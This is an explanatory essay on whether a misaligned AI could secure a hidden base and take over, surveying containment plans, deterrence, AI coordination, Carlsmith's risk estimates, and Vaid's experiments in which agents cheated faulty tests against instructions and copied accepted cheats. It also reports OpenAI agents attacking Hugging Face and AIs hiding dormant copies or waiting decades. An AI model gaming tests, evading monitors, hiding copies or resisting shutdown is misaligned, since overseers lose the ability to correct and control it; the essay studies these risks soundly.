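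In the first half, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

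In every run, participants spent part of the first half arguing about who had done it, because their preferred response depended on the answer:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
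| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

Officials would find it very difficult to hedge by mobilising forces against China while asking for its close cooperation in shutting down networks. If they blamed China for what a rogue AI had done, they would alienate the country whose help they most needed, and might start a war.

Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating data centres would directly threaten an AI's base, so officials could act against the base before they knew it existed.

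Participants struggled more with the details. They wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but didn't know which those were or whether the government could shut them down. In the two runs that discussed the public's role, they disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

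The exercise can't show how often real officials would misjudge an attack, because the designers withheld the answer in the first half and supplied it in the second. A real government might never get confirmation. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that AI could make attacks harder to trace, for instance by flooding investigators with disinformation. (The paper was written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.) The exercise also starts with deaths in Los Angeles, which would get any government's attention, whereas officials might never meet to discuss an AI that quietly traded shares from its base.

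### The threat of retaliation

Karnofsky suggests that people might leave an AI's base alone for the sort of reason that large countries hesitate to attack many small ones. Large countries have several reasons for hesitating, and not all of them apply to an AI.

Some small countries can deter attacks because they could do terrible damage before they lost. North Korea, for example, has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate parts of Seoul. An AI that could release a pathogen or disable a power grid might be protected in the same way, and Sourbut notes that such abilities can work as a deterrent even if the AI never uses them. But the AI would first have to get the weapon and then convince people that it had it. Revealing the weapon would also show that the AI is dangerous, so it would lose whatever protection it had from seeming harmless.

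Other reasons that small countries survive apply much less well to an AI's base. Small countries have allies, and international law forbids invading them. A base has neither protection unless it is on the territory of a government that protects it. Invaders also have to occupy a country and deal with a hostile population, whereas people attacking a base only need to destroy its computers. Many small countries are safe largely because they threaten nobody. A large country gains little by attacking Luxembourg this year and can expect it to be no more dangerous next year. If people thought an AI was hostile and growing, they would see waiting as riskier than attacking.

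People could also cut off a base's electricity and spare parts instead of attacking it. North Korea has lasted through decades of sanctions, but it has farms, mines and millions of workers. A warehouse full of chips would have trouble lasting a month once its fuel ran out. The comparison with North Korea therefore works best for a base that has a sovereign host or a weapon capable of mass killing, and poorly for one that has only servers and money.

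Governments can reduce the damage an AI can threaten by protecting the systems it would attack. A forum post, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, considers a case in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. The post casts doubt on a RAND paper's argument that practical safeguards might hold even against a superintelligence. Human attackers have already beaten several of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. The post also expresses doubt that governments would do years of work against a danger many of them don't yet believe in. But it suggests that requiring several people to approve any dangerous action could help, since an AI would then have to persuade or deceive all of them.

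### Whether people could deter an AI

People might also try to deter the AI, though Generous and colleagues doubt that this would work. Deterrence requires an adversary to notice a threat, weigh the costs and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and they think an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make people do this. They argue that economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computing and energy.

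A threat to destroy its servers could still matter a great deal to the AI in the headquarters argument, even though fines and prison sentences mean nothing to it, because it wants to keep running in order to achieve its aims.

The harder problem is offering the AI something in return, because a threat deters only if the other side expects to be better off by complying. If people intend to switch the AI off as soon as they find it, it gains nothing by behaving well except perhaps time. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that a system that knows its developers will soon replace it may take large risks. To deter such an AI, people would have to make a credible promise to leave it running, which most of them would not want to do. A threat of attack also deters an AI less if it expects some of its copies to survive.

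Gruetzemacher argues that strong defences and credible containment plans would also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover, because it would be less sure of succeeding. This approach doesn't require any promise, but the AI has to believe in the defences, and Generous and colleagues worry about telling it too much. They note that developers currently train AI on published accounts of how people plan to detect and stop it, which they compare to giving an enemy one's war plans.

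### A ladder of responses

Gruetzemacher's plan for containing an AI starts from what the AI needs to operate. These "survival dependencies" are data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution, listed roughly in order of how much harm people would do to themselves by shutting each one down. An AI operating worldwide needs all five, but some of them may be enough to keep one running in a particular place.

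The responses fall into three classes:

| Class | What the authorities might do | Harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, close a single data centre | Small |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres, cut parts of the network, disable robots | Serious disruption |
| 2 | Shut down power and factories over wide areas | Catastrophic, with food, water and medical care at risk for billions |

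The warehouse in the earlier example needs a Class 0 response, while the 240 offices would probably need Class 1, and there may be nothing suitable in between. Gruetzemacher thinks that an AI which has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to have stopped at two or three, so the authorities may have to jump from closing one building to disrupting a whole region. Class 1 measures also work only if the AI is running on infrastructure the authorities can control, so closing data centres won't stop an AI that has moved to household devices.

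For accidents, such as trading systems that set one another off, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. An AI that is deliberately resisting would adapt to an automatic rule and wait for the reset, so officials should escalate step by step, with increasingly senior people authorising each step, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is over.

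An AI can survive containment. If the authorities cut power to a region and later restore it, any copies stored there can start running again, and they may have more information about how people respond. Investigators have to find and remove the copies before lifting the restrictions, a step Gruetzemacher calls "threat neutralization". An AI could make this very difficult by hiding dormant copies beforehand. The surest remedy is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and network equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that people would accept this unless the damage was already close to existential.

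The same harms could stop officials from ordering a shutdown. If a week without power would kill thousands of people, a government will want to be almost certain before ordering it, and reaching that certainty takes time. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food supplies, medicine stocks and backup power in advance. These would save lives in a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher also considers such preparation politically easier than pausing AI development, and it would be useful in ordinary disasters.

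### What governments would need beforehand

Barnett and colleagues write that to halt dangerous AI work in general, governments would need to be able to restrict the training of new models, the running of existing ones, and the further training of finished ones. Against an established base, governments would mostly need to restrict the running of existing models, though they would need all three capacities if the base could train its own successor.

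They grade 35 measures by how ready the technology is. By their count, 15 face no technical obstacle, 12 need significant work, and 8 don't even have working prototypes. The ones most relevant to finding and closing a base are these:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips | High |
| Inspect data centres regularly | High |
| Install controls at data centres, such as kill switches for chips | High |
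| Move AI computing into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
| Build chips that can report their own location | Low |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low |

As in the example of the warehouse and the offices, governments could already inspect large sites but have no good way of watching small ones. Gathering most AI chips into registered data centres would help because any large group of chips found elsewhere would be suspicious in itself. Barnett and colleagues argue that tracking chips should begin soon because it gets harder with every chip sold to an unknown buyer.

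"High" readiness refers only to the technology. Many of the measures would need new laws, and some would need rival countries to let in each other's inspectors. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would greatly expand governments' authority over AI. They think that if governments waited until dangerous AI was in use, they would need far more intrusive measures, which might not work.

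In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues say the authorities would first have to trace which machines the AI was running on, which could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Meanwhile, the authorities could slow its spread by requiring cloud providers, online banks and freelance-work sites to check that their customers are human, and by urging the public not to cooperate with it. These checks would hinder a base that relied on renting servers and hiring contractors, but would be less effective if the AI had a human ally who could pass them.

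### Vermeer's three global options

If a hostile AI had spread around the world and nobody could trace all of it, governments might consider acting on every computer at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), another RAND paper, examines three ways the United States might try this alone and at short notice. Its scenario is much more extreme than one in which an AI has a secure base. The AI is an imminent threat to humanity or the American government, and it may be able to survive without people to maintain it.

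**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse could induce about 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows would weaken it about tenfold, and many data centres may be well shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how well a pulse would work without setting one off.

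Each weapon would also cover only about 100,000 square kilometres at high strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take around 150 detonations, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers might see the launches as an attack and launch their own weapons. The pulse would probably damage power grids more than shielded computers, and people need electricity to survive and fight back. If the AI had protected robots or backups, the attack could leave it in a better position than its opponents.

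**Shutting down the internet.** Without the internet, an AI would find it much harder to copy itself and coordinate its copies. However, engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer considers three places to intervene:

- *Routing.* Large network companies tell one another where to send data. If nearly all of them stopped at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. Many of these companies are outside the United States, which would somehow have to control them all at once.
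- *Names.* A directory system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of it, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most practical option. But stored copies would keep most name lookups working for about a day, and the names exist mainly for people's convenience. A capable AI might manage without them.
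- *Physical connections.* More than 1,500 exchange points link networks together, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would remain, so this would slow the AI's communications without ending them.

Shutting down the internet would also disrupt banks, hospitals, emergency services and governments, and officials would have to organise the rest of the response without it. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading, and somebody would still have to find and remove the existing copies. Gruetzemacher is somewhat more hopeful about partial shutdowns, because authorities can disrupt an AI's work without cutting every connection.

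**AI built to fight AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could be used against a hostile one. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the hostile AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for and delete copies of it. These would do less damage than the other options, and hunter/killer AI could run on whole data centres, while its target might have only stolen computing power. But neither exists, and releasing software that spreads by itself is dangerous even with good intentions. Hunter/killer AI would also have to beat an adversary that has no restrictions while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects that it may not be possible to do both. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for clearing out copies after other measures had contained the AI, since they wouldn't cut off its power or network.

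Vermeer considers using the options together, with the pulse as a last resort, but concludes that even this might fail. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, because they don't have global reach. The paper's conclusion therefore applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. Where the authorities can identify specific targets, Vermeer expects other responses to work better and do less harm.

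Vermeer also assumes that the United States has no time to consult anyone. If countries had agreed on a plan beforehand, each could act quickly against the machines on its own territory, and no country would need to detonate weapons over another's. Participants in all four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted an established back channel to China for this purpose. Condon reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety, although Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Shared information could help each country find the part of a base within its own borders, but the two countries would also have to act at the same time to remove a base spread across both.

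## Whether a secure base would lead to catastrophe

The last premise of the headquarters argument is that AIs with a secure base could become strong enough to defeat everybody else. This doesn't follow just from having a base. Guerrilla armies have held remote territory for decades without coming close to governing the country around them, let alone the world.

### From a base to superior force

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes a scenario in which AIs expand their base, join up with AIs elsewhere and eventually have superior force. Karnofsky suggests this could mean a vast amount of military equipment, control over most other people's computers and weapons, or a few extremely destructive weapons.

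Growth alone probably wouldn't be enough for a secure base to cause a catastrophe. The million-agent base in the earlier example had about one in every 1,900 of the world's AI chips. Suppose it doubled every three months while everyone else's stock of chips doubled every nine. It would match everyone else's stock in about four years, but on present hardware it would then need nearly 3 terawatts, most of the electricity the world now generates. Better chips would reduce the power needed, but nobody could overlook a base anywhere near that size.

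The catastrophe in Karnofsky's story therefore depends mostly on the AIs outside the base. They already run on other people's chips, so the base doesn't have to buy any for them. They may also operate robots or guard computer networks, and if they changed sides, the base would gain their help and people would lose it.

Even then, the AIs might not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. An AI that could beat any one army would still lack it if several countries could destroy its base with missiles. To gain that advantage, the AI would have to disarm those countries, have enough copies elsewhere to survive an attack, or keep them from realising that they ought to attack. An AI without a decisive strategic advantage could still kill a great many people.

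Karnofsky responds to the common objection that AIs have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money online. Until robots improve, though, an AI would need people to do most of its physical work, and some might refuse once they understood what the work was for. This dependence makes a long war against humanity look much less feasible than a single devastating attack.

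### Whether other AIs would balance it

Many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so perhaps no single group of AIs could overpower the rest. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about new military technology. He thinks it fails for AI if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them, because the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

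Much depends on whether the AIs would side with each other. Copies of one model might well do so, but two companies' models could be misaligned in different ways. Both would benefit from escaping human control, yet each might lose everything it cared about if the other took over. Either could also tell people about the plot and hope for better treatment. Karnofsky's reply rebuts the claim that having many AIs is enough to keep people safe, but it doesn't show that the AIs would form one side.

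*When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a mathematical model of this contest. In the model, people and cooperative AIs produce more cooperative AI labour and better monitoring, but they also accidentally produce some uncooperative AI labour ("leakage"). Uncooperative AIs try to produce more of their own kind and get better at evading the monitoring. With the researchers' best guesses for the inputs, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes can lead to a full takeover.

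Several of those inputs are very uncertain, so the 25% is more an illustration than a forecast. On this central path, three-quarters of AI labour is still cooperative, which gives people a large advantage if they know which AIs are cooperative. EleutherAI thinks the most important thing to understand is what happens when uncooperative AIs no longer need human help to persist. At present, nearly all uncooperative behaviour comes from leakage, so developers could reduce it by improving their training. A secure base could become a second source of uncooperative behaviour that developers don't control.

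### Rival countries

Karnofsky's story also leaves out most of international politics. One reader who worked through it, keeping its date of 2036 for the first human-level AI, thought rivalry between the United States and China would probably dominate events, at least at first. The leading country might expect to keep its lead for only six months to two years, so it would be under pressure to turn AI quickly into something it could keep, such as weapons, territory or minerals. It might have little time for the scientific research that Karnofsky's AIs do. Its rival might attack first. It is also not obvious that anyone could find useful work for several hundred million new workers in one year, since even a well-run company would struggle to organise a thousand.

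All this would make it harder for AIs to carry out a long, quiet plan, because a war could destroy their servers or divide them between opposing armies. But the same rivalry could give them a base. Governments that feared each other's missiles and spies would build fortified research sites with their own power supplies and small, isolated staffs. And a country rushing to catch up would have less time to check whether its AI was safe. The reader came to think that a takeover was plausible, but would be more chaotic than Karnofsky's version and wouldn't require hundreds of millions of copies.

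### How far copying is from conspiring

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether AIs lead one another to misbehave. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against their instructions, by writing code designed to pass it.

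Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.

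In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Vaid offers two explanations. The agents might take an accepted cheat as permission, which fits the finding that they copied the same cheat much more often when the record showed that the system had accepted it. Or they might simply learn a method that works, which would explain why so many copied the cheat even after it was rejected.

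Neither explanation involves a conspiracy. To conspire, agents would need a common aim and a way to trust each other to pursue it. They would also have to hide their plan from people and sometimes do worse at their own tasks to further it. Vaid's agents could cheat without any of this, because the cheat helped each of them pass its own test. They cheated about as often when the cheater posted a message recommending the cheat (53 of 84 agents) as they did without the message (54 of 84).

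Honest agents had much more influence. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated after one. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. (Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model did worse than a rival in another researcher's experiment, so this may depend on the setting.)

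The habit didn't last well either. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was only 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

OpenAI's agents came much closer to conspiring when they attacked Hugging Face, since hundreds of them divided up the work and some sacrificed their own chances of success to help the others. Vaid's results suggest how a plan like that might spread to agents that had no part in making it. The AIs Karnofsky describes might not all need to share a goal if many would join in once they saw others doing it. But agents that copy others so readily would be unreliable allies, because one or two warnings could get most of them to stop.

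### Whether people would act on warning signs

Karnofsky guesses that there would be some warning signs before an AI takeover, but he doubts that people could stop it in time, because open fighting could start as suddenly as it does in a revolution.

The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI's staff twice found the agents' message board without understanding what it meant, but after the attack the company changed its monitoring and paused some training. People responded once the warning was large enough, though they also kept building more capable models.

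Carlsmith explains why they might keep going even if the warnings got worse. He imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees much cleverer than people. The chimps will design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gives them enough food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more. During a pandemic, the pressure to use them would be enormous. Anyone who refused would also fall behind competitors who used them. As more companies and countries got chimps, the chance that at least one owner was reckless would grow.

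The warnings might also stop. Carlsmith expects a misaligned AI to make fewer revealing mistakes as it gets better at predicting what people will notice, although people may get better at noticing too. A fall in reported misbehaviour could therefore mean that AIs have become safer or harder to catch. To tell the difference, EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and retesting them with new tools. If the new tools find a lot of misbehaviour that earlier tests missed, today's tests are probably missing a lot too.

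### How fast AI is improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI is improving quickly, which would leave people less time to act on a warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

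The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But it found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

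Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. The redactions also affect the question of whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes from the report that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of various bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.)

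Rapid progress doesn't mean that current models are about to take over. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce this result:

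1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter about equally and that AI speeds up only the work. The work must then go faster by the square of the first figure, or 4 to 9 times.
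3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need a still larger boost to keep going at the new rate. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her model also implies a limit on what a secure base could do alone. Suppose a base had as much research labour as a leading company but only a hundredth of the computing power for experiments. Under the assumption in step 2, it would find better methods at a tenth of the company's speed, because the square root of 1/100 is 1/10. An AI on rented servers would therefore tend to fall behind the AIs that people could use against it. An AI hidden inside the company wouldn't have this problem if it could use the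 company's experiments and get into each new model. Faster progress therefore strengthens Cotra's story of agents taking over a company from within more than it strengthens the story of an escaped AI building a rival research programme.

### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will.

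Kapoor and colleagues think many people see only half of this. Some assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They say this group includes both AI company executives and some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Others understand the obstacles well but treat existing institutions as fixed and try to fit AI around them.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. The researchers ask how trials could be made quicker, for example by doing some of the testing on computers, a question they think a defender of the status quo would not ask. They see institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform.

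They apply similar reasoning to safety. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models and keeping them from people who would misuse them. They favour many defences at once, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. For the headquarters argument, this would mean ensuring that hospitals, power companies and governments could withstand an attack even if nobody found the base in time.

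They take the possibility of AI automating AI research seriously, but think most tests of it use tasks where success is easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This fits reasonably well with METR's findings, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and didn't find that AI could do the most important research alone.

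Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species, which is close to what Karnofsky does when he compares AIs to people on another planet.

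Kapoor and colleagues' view is a good reason to doubt that a base could grow into a world power within months. Its inventions would be worth little until somebody manufactured and bought them. If armies and factories adopted AI slowly, fewer AIs would be in useful places to join an attack. But a hostile AI could ignore some of the obstacles that slow a drug company. It wouldn't wait for a regulator to approve a weapon, and it could steal money without winning any customers. Institutions that adopt AI slowly would also be slow to defend themselves. The view is therefore stronger as a forecast of how AI will change the economy than as a reason to expect protection from an AI that breaks the rules.

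### An AI that waits

If institutions change slowly, an AI could wait for them. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an advanced AI might be practically immortal, so it would lose little by waiting decades. It could become part of energy grids, finance, healthcare and communications, and earn people's trust by being useful. By the time it acted openly, people would depend on it too heavily to resist. Such an AI wouldn't need to speed up adoption, because each organisation that came to rely on it would improve its position.

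Waiting also has risks for the AI. If it had a 3% chance of being exposed each year, it would have only about a 40% chance of staying hidden for 30 years. People would also be improving their tools for looking inside AI systems during that time. Discovery in the twentieth year would be as damaging to the AI as discovery in the first.

Competition is probably a bigger problem for a patient AI. Yampolskiy is writing about a superintelligence, which might stay ahead of everyone else, but an AI of roughly human ability couldn't count on that. With models improving as fast as they are now, it could be obsolete within a few years, and its successors might have different aims. To benefit from waiting, it would have to keep improving itself or win over each new generation of models. A patient AI is therefore most worrying if progress slows after it has gained its position, or if it helps build its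 successors.

### A worked example with probabilities

Carlsmith gives a probability to each of his six premises about what happens by 2070, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans, and understands what it would gain from power | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
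| Some of the AI that people use seeks power in ways that cause great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Carlsmith said he would raise this a bit to allow for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

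None of the premises mentions a secure base, but it fits most naturally in the fifth, because AIs that people could easily switch off would have trouble disempowering everybody. Suppose that the AIs in the fourth premise have a 50% chance of securing a base, an 80% chance of disempowering everybody if they do, and no chance otherwise. This gives Carlsmith's figure of 40%, since 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the AIs could also succeed without a base, the chances might instead be 70% with one and 10% without, which also average to 40%. Both splits are invented for illustration and aren't Carlsmith's. The table shows how the final probability changes with the chance of securing a base.

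| Chance of securing a base | Catastrophe, if AIs can't win without a base | Catastrophe, if they sometimes can |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 10.3% | 9.0% |

If an AI needs a secure base to cause a catastrophe, the risk is proportional to its chance of securing one. Changing that chance affects the risk less if a catastrophe could also happen without a base. For example, preventing AIs from securing a base would do little to reduce the risk from people gradually handing over control.

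Some people object that multiplying the probabilities of a long list of steps makes the risk look too small. People are reluctant to say that anything is 95% or 99% likely, so each extra step tends to bring the total down, even if it was almost certain to happen. Someone could split "the AI secures a base" into ten steps, give each a seemingly generous 80%, and end up with 11%. The steps also tend to be correlated. If AIs were good enough at deception to get a base, they would probably be good at keeping it, so the later steps should be given higher probabilities once the earlier ones are assumed to have happened. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same result.

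Raising each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities by ten percentage points would change his answer from 5% to 12%, and lowering each by ten points would change it to a little under 2%. People could also overestimate the risk, since a detailed story can make an unlikely chain of events feel natural. Writing out the steps is probably more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling on a number.

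### Where sceptics and worriers disagree

EleutherAI notes that people in AI safety put the chance of an AI takeover anywhere from under 1% to over 99%. In a project published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger to look for the reasons their estimates differed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

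One of the most useful questions they found was closely related to a secure base. The question was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated. Even so, they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

The wording may be part of the reason. An AI could avoid deactivation by renting space from several cloud companies, so that a new copy started whenever somebody shut one down. It could also get into well-guarded private computing clusters and run there undetected, which would be far harder for a large model. A sceptic might accept that the first will happen soon and still doubt the second.

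The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30%, and the worried group 40%, for the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population, or very low wellbeing. This suggests they disagreed more about how soon AI might do terrible harm than about whether it could.

### Stand-offs and bargains

An AI with a secure base could also do a great deal of damage and then lose. Carlsmith's probabilities for his first four premises multiply to about 13.5%, and he gives a 60% chance that the harm in the fourth stops short of disempowering humanity. His figures therefore imply about an 8% chance that AIs seeking power do something like a trillion dollars of damage without winning, compared with 5% for the full catastrophe.

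Or neither side might win. People might leave the base alone because an attack would bring too many losses, while the AI was too weak to expand. This could last a long time, but probably only if the AI wasn't growing.

The two sides might then try to make a deal. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 30% chance of gaining control of all the world's resources by attacking, and will lose everything if it fails. If it values each additional unit of resources equally, it should prefer any guaranteed share above 30% to attacking. If it mainly wants enough for some limited purpose, it should accept much less. But if it expects its chance of winning to rise to 60% in two years, it would do better to stall. Neither side could easily trust the other to keep the agreement, since no court would enforce it.

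Karnofsky says it would be nice to reach a compromise that respected AIs' rights, if they have any. He wouldn't plan on getting one from AIs that could defeat people entirely, because he expects they would run the world according to their own goals. A deal therefore seems most feasible while the AI is still weak, when people also have the least reason to offer it anything. An AI that wanted only to keep running on a few racks of servers would be easy to satisfy, but people would need some way to check that it wanted nothing more.
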